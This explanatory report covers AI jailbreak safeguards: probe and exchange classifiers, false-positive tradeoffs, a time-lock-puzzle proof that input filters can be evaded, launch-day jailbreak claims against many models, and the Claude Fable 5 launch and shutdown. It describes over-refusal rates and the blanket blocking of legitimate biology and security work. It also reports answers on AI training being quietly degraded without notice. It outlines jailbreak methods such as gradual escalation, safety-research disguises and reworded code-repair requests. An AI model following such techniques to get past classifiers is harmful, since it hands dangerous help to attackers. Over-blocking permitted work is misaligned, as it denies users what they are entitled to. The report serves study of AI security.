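Here x is the list of numbers that the main model has already computed for the text so far, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. Because the probe reuses the main model's work, it adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic on to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

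Paid testers attacked all four designs. A high-risk jailbreak in the table is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Relative running cost | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
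| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing overhead is clear. In a separate post, Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent for Claude Opus 4. The gain in strength is less certain, because testers found so few jailbreaks. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which wasn't universal. If that version had been as weak as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and testers would have found one or none almost half the time. Even at the original design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks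 of the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless queries fell 87 percent, from 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 percent. But when the original design was rebuilt for the new study, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third.

The probe also probably makes somewhat different mistakes from a separate classifier, which is an advantage because layered safeguards need that independence. On jailbreak attempts, its scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Anthropic argues, perhaps rightly, that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. But some jailbreaks measured in *HARC* suppressed a model's internal signal of harm, so attackers can probably fool a probe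 too.

### When the words don't reveal the purpose

The research classifiers covered a fairly easy subject, since few people have a legitimate reason to purify a nerve agent. Harmful requests are much harder to separate from legitimate ones in computer security, because a hired tester and a criminal may send the same request. The table gives the reasoning behind the four categories Anthropic uses for Fable 5.

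| Category | Examples | Reasoning | Intended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data out | Helps attackers far more than defenders | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, gaining higher privileges, building exploits | Routine for professionals, but closely resembles a real attack | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
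| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Used more for defence than attack | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, studying captured malware | Little chance of abuse | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A classifier can't check a user's identity or authorisation, so the policy for high-risk work blocks everyone. In the prohibited category, Anthropic blocks evading detection and moving data out of a network because they appear so often in real attacks, even though it acknowledges that defenders regularly practise both.

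Some of the boundaries depend on facts outside the conversation. Finding a software flaw counts as low risk if other widely available models could find it and as high risk if they couldn't. The same request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model.

Biology has the same problem. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it couldn't yet separate the dangerous ones precisely enough. Over the following weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that the new classifier sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests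 to a weaker model.

Many of the earlier blocks therefore came from a crude boundary that better training could improve. Students and patients benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, because reading a request more carefully can't reveal whether the virologist who sent it is honest. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it published no miss rate to compare with the 85 percent figure.

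### What a wider safety margin costs

When a developer can't separate two groups of requests by their text, it has to choose which mistakes to make more often. The following example is illustrative, with invented figures. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

0.99 × 100 = 99 harmful requests stopped

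0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless requests blocked

The filter correctly classifies 99 percent of harmful requests and 99 percent of harmless ones, yet fewer than 1 in 100 of the requests it blocks are harmful. Harmless requests are so much more common that the 1 percent blocked by mistake far outnumber the harmful requests blocked correctly.

Changing the safety margin changes both numbers. The narrow and wide settings here are invented too.

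| Margin | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 1 | 9,999 |
| Wide | 99.9% | 5% | 0.1 on average | 49,995 |

Moving from the middle setting to the wide one blocks about 40,000 more harmless requests and stops, on average, 0.9 more harmful ones. That small reduction in misses matters much more than the table suggests when a persistent attacker rewords blocked requests and tries again. If each try had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries. With the wide margin's 0.1 percent, the chance would be about 10 percent. Neither figure would hold exactly, because real tries aren't independent and the attacker is looking for wording that works much better than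 average.

A developer can also set a wider margin if a mistaken block does less harm to the user. Fable 5 usually passes blocked requests to another capable model, so most users get an answer even when the classifier is wrong. At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.05 percent in the classifier research, which counts refused queries about a much narrower subject, but it gives some idea of how much more a filter has to block when it covers most of biology and a large part of computer security. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, called the filters "almost certainly stricter" than those on any other frontier model.

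Anthropic briefly tried to avoid part of this trade-off by hiding a safeguard. When users asked Fable 5 for help with training frontier language models, the system gave them worse answers without telling them. Customers objected, and Anthropic made the change of model visible within days. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that attackers can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. Honest users need to be notified of a block to know what happened, but attackers can use the same notice to learn which wordings fail.

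Every correction involves the same trade-off. The classifier that Anthropic added after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards blocks their technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. As of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still told users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity work. The checks also cover files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document can trigger a block even when the user's message is harmless.

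### Could any outside filter catch everything?

Better training and wider margins reduce the number of misses, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain assumptions, no filter can eliminate them.

Ball and colleagues consider a filter that reads prompts before a model does. The filter must let ordinary prompts through, can't see the model's weights, and must run significantly faster than the model. They give a practical reason for the speed condition. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the developer could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

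The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a piece of cryptography that its maker can produce quickly but that anyone else needs a long time to solve. A standard version multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks another number r, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after squaring r, t times in a row, and dividing by n. Without the secret primes, there is no known way to skip the t squarings or do them in parallel. The maker, who has the primes, can shrink the exponent first. With n = 5 × 7 = 35, r = 2 and t = 5, the exponent is 32. The maker subtracts (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24, leaving 8, and 2⁸ = 256 leaves a remainder of 11. Five squarings give the same answer. With a very large t and secret primes hundreds of digits long, the maker still finishes quickly, while everyone else has to do all the squarings.

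An attacker can use the puzzle's answer as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random digits. The attacker then writes an ordinary prompt, using the digits to choose between equally natural words, so the finished prompt reads like any other. A model built to decode such prompts can recover the digits from the wording, solve the puzzle, decrypt the instruction and follow it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. It must either let both through or block both.

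The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that today's models behave like it. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case. The comparison is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how often a real filter will fail.

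A second theorem covers filters that also read the answer, even filters more powerful than the model. It applies when the harm is hard to recognise. One of the paper's examples is a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a known poison are much closer to that case, so the theorem matters less for the classifiers described here than its general wording suggests.

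The weakness described by the first theorem also exists in a simpler form that doesn't require cryptography. Attackers already look for text that a large model can interpret and a small filter can't. A follow-up paper, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), reports that the same imbalance affects filters in commercial products.

Developers can also work outside the theorem's assumptions. An exchange classifier reads the model's answer, which may reveal what the model found in the prompt. A probe reads the model's internal activity, which the theorem assumes a filter can't see, so it can use the results of computation too large for a small filter to repeat. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a system like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, but it doesn't guarantee that such a system will catch everything.

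## How soon after launch have new models been broken?

Six of the ten launches in the table drew a public jailbreak claim within about five days, three of them within a day. The list is selective, because a launch usually gets this kind of attention only when somebody announces a success. "Pliny" is Pliny the Liberator, who posted the Grok 4.5 screenshots. NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX and AIM Intelligence are security companies, and FAR.AI is the nonprofit that runs the AI Security Leaderboard.

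| Model and release date | First public claim | Claimant | Content obtained | Prompts alone? | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | About two days | NeuralTrust | Prohibited instructions | Yes | None known of this claim; a different jailbreak worked reliably that autumn |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, early August 2025 | Within hours | Pliny | Prohibited instructions | Apparently | None known; screenshots only |
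| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Within a day | NeuralTrust, Tenable, SPLX | Mainly instructions for a Molotov cocktail | Yes | None known, but the companies reported separately |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | About two weeks | AIM Intelligence | Smallpox, sarin, explosives | Apparently | None known; prompts unpublished |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | About five days | AIM Intelligence | Sarin, smallpox, anthrax | Yes | None known |
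| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 24 April 2026 | 17 days, with an older public jailbreak | FAR.AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, terrorism | Yes | FAR.AI is itself an outside tester |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Shortly after launch | Pliny | Cyberattacks, chemistry | Yes, using several agents | Anthropic disputes the claim |
| Grok 4.5, 8 July 2026 | Within hours | Pliny | Drugs, explosives, malicious software | Yes | FAR.AI broke the model three weeks later |
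| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No dated launch claim found | An independent researcher tested it later | Weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | An AI grader scored the answers |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | No credible claim found | – | – | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra was released in stages, so people could not all start attacking it on the same day. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing that included jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. The lack of public claims to have jailbroken Astra is consistent with that, but it is also consistent with people having found jailbreaks and reported them privately.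 The table also omits Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder, which is not evidence that they resisted jailbreaks.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

NeuralTrust reported jailbreaking Grok 4 two days after its release in July 2025. A month later, it reported jailbreaking GPT-5 one day after release, and two other companies made similar claims at about the same time. OpenAI had just introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. A spokesperson told SC Media that internal and external testers had spent about 5,000 hours red-teaming the model (*GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*). That total doesn't show how many hours went into the kinds of jailbreaks the companies used.

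NeuralTrust got instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages, and Tenable got them after four. Both escalated gradually, NeuralTrust through a story and Tenable through questions about history. NeuralTrust said that none of its messages was openly malicious. This kind of attack was well known before GPT-5 came out. Safe-completion training was supposed to make the wording of a request matter less, but a series of harmless-looking messages still produced the instructions.

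SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5. With no safety instructions in its system prompt, the model scored 13.6 percent for safety and 2.4 percent for security. Adding basic safety instructions raised the scores to 57.1 and 43.4 percent. Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise* (2025) quotes SPLX's warning that the model was "nearly unusable for enterprise", but the warning was about the model without those instructions, a setup that businesses use much less often.

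SPLX also rated GPT-5 as less robust than the older GPT-4o, while OpenAI's system card showed the two models performing comparably on StrongREJECT, an academic test of jailbreak resistance. The companies used different tests, and SPLX designed its own, so it's hard to say which gives the better picture. In its reply to SC Media, OpenAI didn't dispute the individual jailbreaks and said it was continually improving its safeguards.

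Two days earlier, OpenAI had released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, and described them as resistant to jailbreaks after extensive adversarial training. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reported that Pliny announced a bypass within hours and posted screenshots of the answers. An attacker with the weights could have removed the refusals anyway, as Davies has pointed out, so the prompt jailbreak mattered less for these models than it would for a model that only its developer runs.

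### Five minutes, thirty minutes

Two of the fastest claimed jailbreaks come from AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company, but neither advertised time seems to be the time since launch.

In early December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, AIM Intelligence said it had jailbroken the model with five minutes of work. Android Authority, citing a Korean newspaper, reported that the researchers obtained detailed steps for making the smallpox virus and called them "viable". They then had the model build a website with instructions for sarin gas and home-made explosives, and write a satirical slide deck about its own failure. Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro Raises Safety Questions* noted that AIM Intelligence had not published its prompts or full results, so outsiders couldn't fully verify the claim.

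The Claude Opus 4.6 claim followed two months later. CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*, which largely repeats AIM Intelligence's announcement, says the company broke the model 30 minutes after its release on 6 February 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Memo*, was already writing about the released model on 5 February, though time zones could explain the difference. Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026) dates the announcement to five days after release and describes the 30 minutes as the time the bypass took. It also says Anthropic had not replied publicly.

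Working time is probably a better measure of safeguards than the date of a press release, but it depends on when the count starts. A team that has spent months refining a technique on other models may need only minutes to try it on a new one, and those months don't appear in the headline.

AIM Intelligence also offered an explanation for the Opus 4.6 result. Anthropic reported in its system card that the model refused about 14 percent of queries on AI safety research, down from about 60 percent. AIM Intelligence said this change had opened a "near-universal jailbreak vector", because attackers could present harmful requests as safety research. That is plausible, since such disguises are common. But AIM Intelligence described success on "multiple sensitive topics" and did not give a success rate across a fixed set of requests, which it would need to support the term "universal".

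*From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post by an independent researcher, provides some contrary evidence. Its jailbreak, which grew out of a safety research tool, got no fully harmful answers from Opus 4.6 across 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. AIM Intelligence used a different prompt, so both results can be true. Together they suggest that Opus 4.6 had a weakness in this area that some prompts disguised as research exploited and others didn't.

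### Old jailbreaks on new models

The jailbreak used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro predated the model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, reported FAR.AI's tests of the model on 11 May. *Limitations & Safety* (2026), a page on an unofficial site about the model, implies a release date of about 24 April and found no independent red-teaming of V4 in the first three days.

FAR.AI first sent its harmful requests without a jailbreak, and the model refused all of them. The testers then reused, unchanged, a prompt shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt worked on every request in every domain they tried. Using it took about 15 minutes of effort and required access only to the user's message.

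Two other attacks each succeeded on 99.6 percent of requests, and on at least 98 percent in every domain. One also used the system prompt and took about 45 minutes. The other also required writing the start of the model's reply and took about two and a half hours. The attack that needed neither was the easiest and most successful of the three, and the most people could use it.

Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken DeepSeek model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas the disguises used against Anthropic's classifiers had made Claude much less accurate. DeepSeek can add filters to its own service, but it published the model's weights and can't repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

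The 17 days in the table are the time from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's release until someone measured the failure and published it. They are very weak evidence of how long the model resisted jailbreaking, because the old prompt would presumably have worked on the first day.

The independent researcher's jailbreak is a similar case involving several developers. In August 2025 the researcher was building a system that generated examples of badly behaved AI agents to help train monitors. On 9 September it occurred to them that the system's main prompt could be misused. They took two to three hours to get it working reliably as a jailbreak on one model, and after about three days they had confirmed that it worked on three of the four frontier models they tried. Every part of the technique was already public.

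The researcher began reporting the jailbreak to developers that month. Some fixed it, but others kept releasing new models that it still worked on. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released well after the reports began, gave fully harmful answers to 26 of 29 requests about cyberattacks at its lowest reasoning setting.

The same post has the best available evidence on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. With reasoning turned off, the jailbreak worked on about 20 percent of the 179 requests. With reasoning turned on, it worked on none, and in at least 86 percent of cases the model's written reasoning identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. For its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, the jailbreak worked on 99.4 percent of requests with reasoning off and 23.5 percent with it on. A headline about Kimi K3 being broken would probably not mention that this prompt worked only with reasoning off.

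### Who does this, and why

Pliny is the best-known person making launch-day claims. *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, an admiring online profile, says that Pliny had no background in software engineering, appeared on TIME's 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and received an unrestricted grant from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It also mentions short red-teaming contracts. A reputation for speed has evidently become valuable, and a claim made on launch day reaches many more people than one made a month later.

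Security companies attack famous new models partly because a success advertises their skill to businesses that might hire them. One reader in the Slashdot discussion dismissed the GPT-5 reports as free advertising for a company selling chatbot security. This commercial interest doesn't make a result false, and companies can lose credibility by announcing breaks that others can't reproduce. But it does affect what they choose to publish, such as how many minutes a break took and an alarming example, without the number of failed attempts.

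Academic and nonprofit researchers want attention too. Blue41's *Jailbreaking playground*, a post hosted by the Belgian university KU Leuven, says that security researchers take pride in bypassing restrictions and enjoy the media coverage. It also argues that companies don't care about jailbreaking and that this is partly reasonable. But researchers tend to publish more details that others can assess. Struppek and colleagues reported success rates, effort and access requirements for each attack. The independent researcher named the test set and the grading rule, and had a biologist at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio review some of the answers.

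### Pliny's universal claim of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, about two weeks after the Grok 4.5 screenshots, Pliny claimed to have a universal technique that worked against all the leading models, and withheld it so that developers could hear about it first. If true, this would be far more serious than any of the launch-day claims, because one reusable method could defeat safeguards that several companies had built separately.

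No developer is known to have confirmed Pliny's claim, and neither the technique nor an outside test of it appears to be public. Five days after the claim, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at an estimated cost below $14,000. That makes an easy universal technique somewhat less likely, but FAR.AI could only test the attacks it had, and Pliny might have found one it missed.

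Withholding the technique was reasonable. Reporting a jailbreak to several developers also takes a long time, as the independent researcher found. Some developers had no clear way to receive a report, and others attached restrictions that made it difficult to coordinate with their competitors. Months of silence could therefore be due to slow repairs, a private agreement, or a claim that turned out to be wrong.

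But a jailbreaker can provide evidence without making the prompt public. The independent researcher published success rates for 23 models from seven developers, but shared the prompt privately with the affected developers they could reach and offered AI safety institutes a fuller version of the post on request. No comparable public evidence supports Pliny's claim, so it is best treated as unconfirmed for now.

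### Why the record makes models look weaker and claims look alike

People who attack a new model and fail rarely write about it. The time to the first public claim is the time taken by the quickest successful attacker who chose to publish, out of an unknown number who tried. If n people attack a model independently on its first day, and each has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

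1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 50 people attack a new model on its first day and each has a 5 percent chance of breaking it (both figures are invented), the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92 percent, even though nearly all of them fail. If the next model is ten times harder to break, each attacker has a 0.5 percent chance, but if its fame attracts 500 attackers, the chance of a first-day break is still about 92 percent. Safeguards could therefore improve a great deal while first-day breaks were reported just as often. Something like this may have happened, since Davies' team found models much harder to break but still broke them all.

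Screenshots like those of Grok 4.5 don't show whether the answers are correct, as Penligent noted. The SecureBio biologist who reviewed answers from Gemini and Grok models found that some of the technical instructions were incomplete or scientifically wrong, but that the answers also contained extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous subjects. Someone without a biologist's training would probably have found all the answers equally convincing.

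Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the researcher's 179 requests without a jailbreak, and nearly all of those answers included a note that the information was well documented and public. A screenshot of one of those answers below an elaborate prompt would look like a jailbreak, even though the prompt had made no difference.

Experts rarely check the content that jailbroken models produce. In December 2026 the BBC used jailbreaking tricks to get instructions for explosive devices from Gemini and Grok, and had licensed explosives experts test them. *Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the instructions worked. This is much better evidence than a screenshot, but both chatbots were already in wide use, so it doesn't show how soon after launch a model can be jailbroken.

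Attackers also tend to show the easiest content first. Many Slashdot readers were unimpressed by the GPT-5 result, since instructions for a Molotov cocktail are all over the internet. Others compared it to the harmless test file that antivirus software should detect if it is working. One added that practising on pathogens would be riskier.

A petrol-bomb recipe shows that the model gave an answer its developer had tried to prevent. The same prompt might not get help with a nerve agent, though, because developers put their strongest safeguards around a few very dangerous subjects. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, for example, would not be expected to block a question about petrol bombs. AIM Intelligence's claims are more worrying because they concern these heavily guarded subjects, but they are also among the least documented.

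Reports use the word "broken" for very different events, including a petrol-bomb recipe obtained in three messages, a reusable prompt that worked on every weapons request FAR.AI sent to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the Fable 5 jailbreak that led to action by the US government. Willison noted that Anthropic called the Fable 5 case "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

### What the speed does establish

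A genuine launch-week claim shows that someone with ordinary access and no inside knowledge could get at least one answer the developer meant to block. The GPT-5 reports are fairly convincing on this, because three companies separately reached the same conclusion within a day and two of them described their methods. The reports also show that a familiar kind of weakness remained after thousands of hours of red-teaming.

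A genuine jailbreak claim shows that a model's safeguards had failed by the date of the claim. They may have failed earlier for someone who didn't report it, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's presumably would have on its first day. A period without claims doesn't prove that safeguards held, so the lack of claims about Astra in the autumn is weaker evidence that its safeguards are strong than a fast break is that another model's are weak.

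How soon someone claims to have broken a new model is a poor guide to which models are safer. Pliny claimed to have broken both Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 soon after they came out, but when FAR.AI attacked both models under the same conditions that July, it broke only Grok 4.5.

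## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was released?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had shut the model off for every customer, after Amazon researchers reported getting past the model's safeguards and the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. The launch is unusually well documented because Anthropic published detailed test results and both sides of the dispute talked to reporters. But Amazon's report doesn't appear to be public, and many of the claims about it come from people with an interest in the outcome.

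Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Without safeguards, the model underlying Fable 5 succeeded in 88.4 percent of trials, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable model for general use. A jailbreak that got past the safeguards to this extra ability would be far more serious than one that got only what Opus 4.8 could already do. Much of the argument in June was about which kind of jailbreak Amazon had found.

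### Testing before launch

Anthropic prepared offensive tasks for its testers, such as exploiting a flaw, writing ransomware and taking over a target system. It chose tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. Testers looked for narrow and universal jailbreaks.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
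| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, and some steps of longer attacks |
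| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, nothing universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreaks |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | No tasks completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single requests |

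Participants in the public bounty made their 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Anthropic had fitted Opus 4.8 with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a separate probe trained on the same data, since each probe works on only one model. The two setups were similar, but only the much smaller private bounty tested Fable 5 with its own safeguards.

The number of attempts also overstates how thorough the public bounty was. Participants made 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours, or one every 36 seconds on average, so many were probably quick rewordings. Both successful jailbreaks were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses, and each had to be tailored to its task.

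Anthropic acknowledged several limits to this testing. Unlike paying customers, bounty participants couldn't reach the model through its programming interface, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Identity checks and a short testing period also reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself.

Anthropic's automated attacker could break a task into small pieces and rewind whenever Fable 5 blocked it. It completed 5 percent of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 and 73 percent on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were stronger than the old ones, since the attacker was the same for all three models. It is weaker evidence of how well they would stop skilled people, because the attacker was a version of Opus 4.7.

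The UK AI Security Institute made the most worrying progress. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long one. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the hours spent shouldn't be used to compare Fable 5 with other models.

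Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's testers had got part of the way to a jailbreak in roughly that time and were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. "No universal jailbreak" was therefore an accurate description of the results on 9 June, though the test was unfinished.

### Pliny's claim

Soon after the launch, Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and described a method that used several AI agents.

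Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5. It said the rest contained general information from public sources and gave an attacker no significant help beyond tools already available. According to Anthropic, Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects. The company also said it had reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed them.

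Anthropic's account is plausible because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a conversation that begins with Fable 5 can include answers from the older model. But Anthropic did not tell SecurityWeek which model wrote the disputed answers. Nobody outside the company is known to have checked its account, and only Anthropic has the records that could confirm or refute it.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a "jailbreak". Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help with a high-risk activity. Getting around the model's own refusals is not enough by that standard. If at least some of the screenshots came from Fable 5, Pliny may well have gotten around its refusals without obtaining anything the classifiers were meant to block.

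0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, also reported that 11 of its known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on the first day (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). It had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. 0DIN has a commercial interest in people worrying about jailbreaks, but its figures support Anthropic's claim of a large improvement. They don't measure how harmful the answers were.

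### Amazon's report and the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, to say that Anthropic's new models could be jailbroken. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon gave officials a report of its findings that night, and at least five other companies had called the administration by Friday morning.

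Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose from a shutdown. It would not discuss what it had told the government. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report in which a single unnamed source said that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If true, this would make the warning less surprising.

An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining what the threat was.

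The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

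### What the Amazon researchers found

The fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic showed her the paper and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

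By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

The classifier blocked the request for a review but not a differently worded request for closely related work. This gave little protection, because a model can't repair a flaw without finding it. Moussouris argued that the rewording was not a bypass, because finding, repairing and testing are what defenders need a model to do. But if Anthropic meant to block the review, the rewording did get around the block.

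Anthropic said the finding was a borderline case that fell within the classifiers' safety margin. It then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report.

In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight models named in Anthropic's retest could produce the same demonstration, including the small and much cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, Amazon's technique did not give access to the abilities that made the underlying model unusually dangerous.

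The evidence for the retest is Anthropic's own post, which names the models but doesn't give the prompts, the number of tries or the success rates. Moussouris's description makes the result easier to believe because the work sounds routine, but she read a report and did not repeat the experiment.

The exploit demonstration is also harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account than the rest. The company's statement on the night of the shutdown mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it first mentioned the exploit code in its post of 30 June. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development. However, the code may have been one of the test scripts that Moussouris described, because a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the original flaw. In that case, the code would be equally useful to defenders and attackers.

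If weaker models can do the same work, little harm probably resulted, but the safeguards may still have failed. For its pre-launch tests, Anthropic deliberately chose tasks that weaker models could usually do, and it still counted a completed task as a jailbreak.

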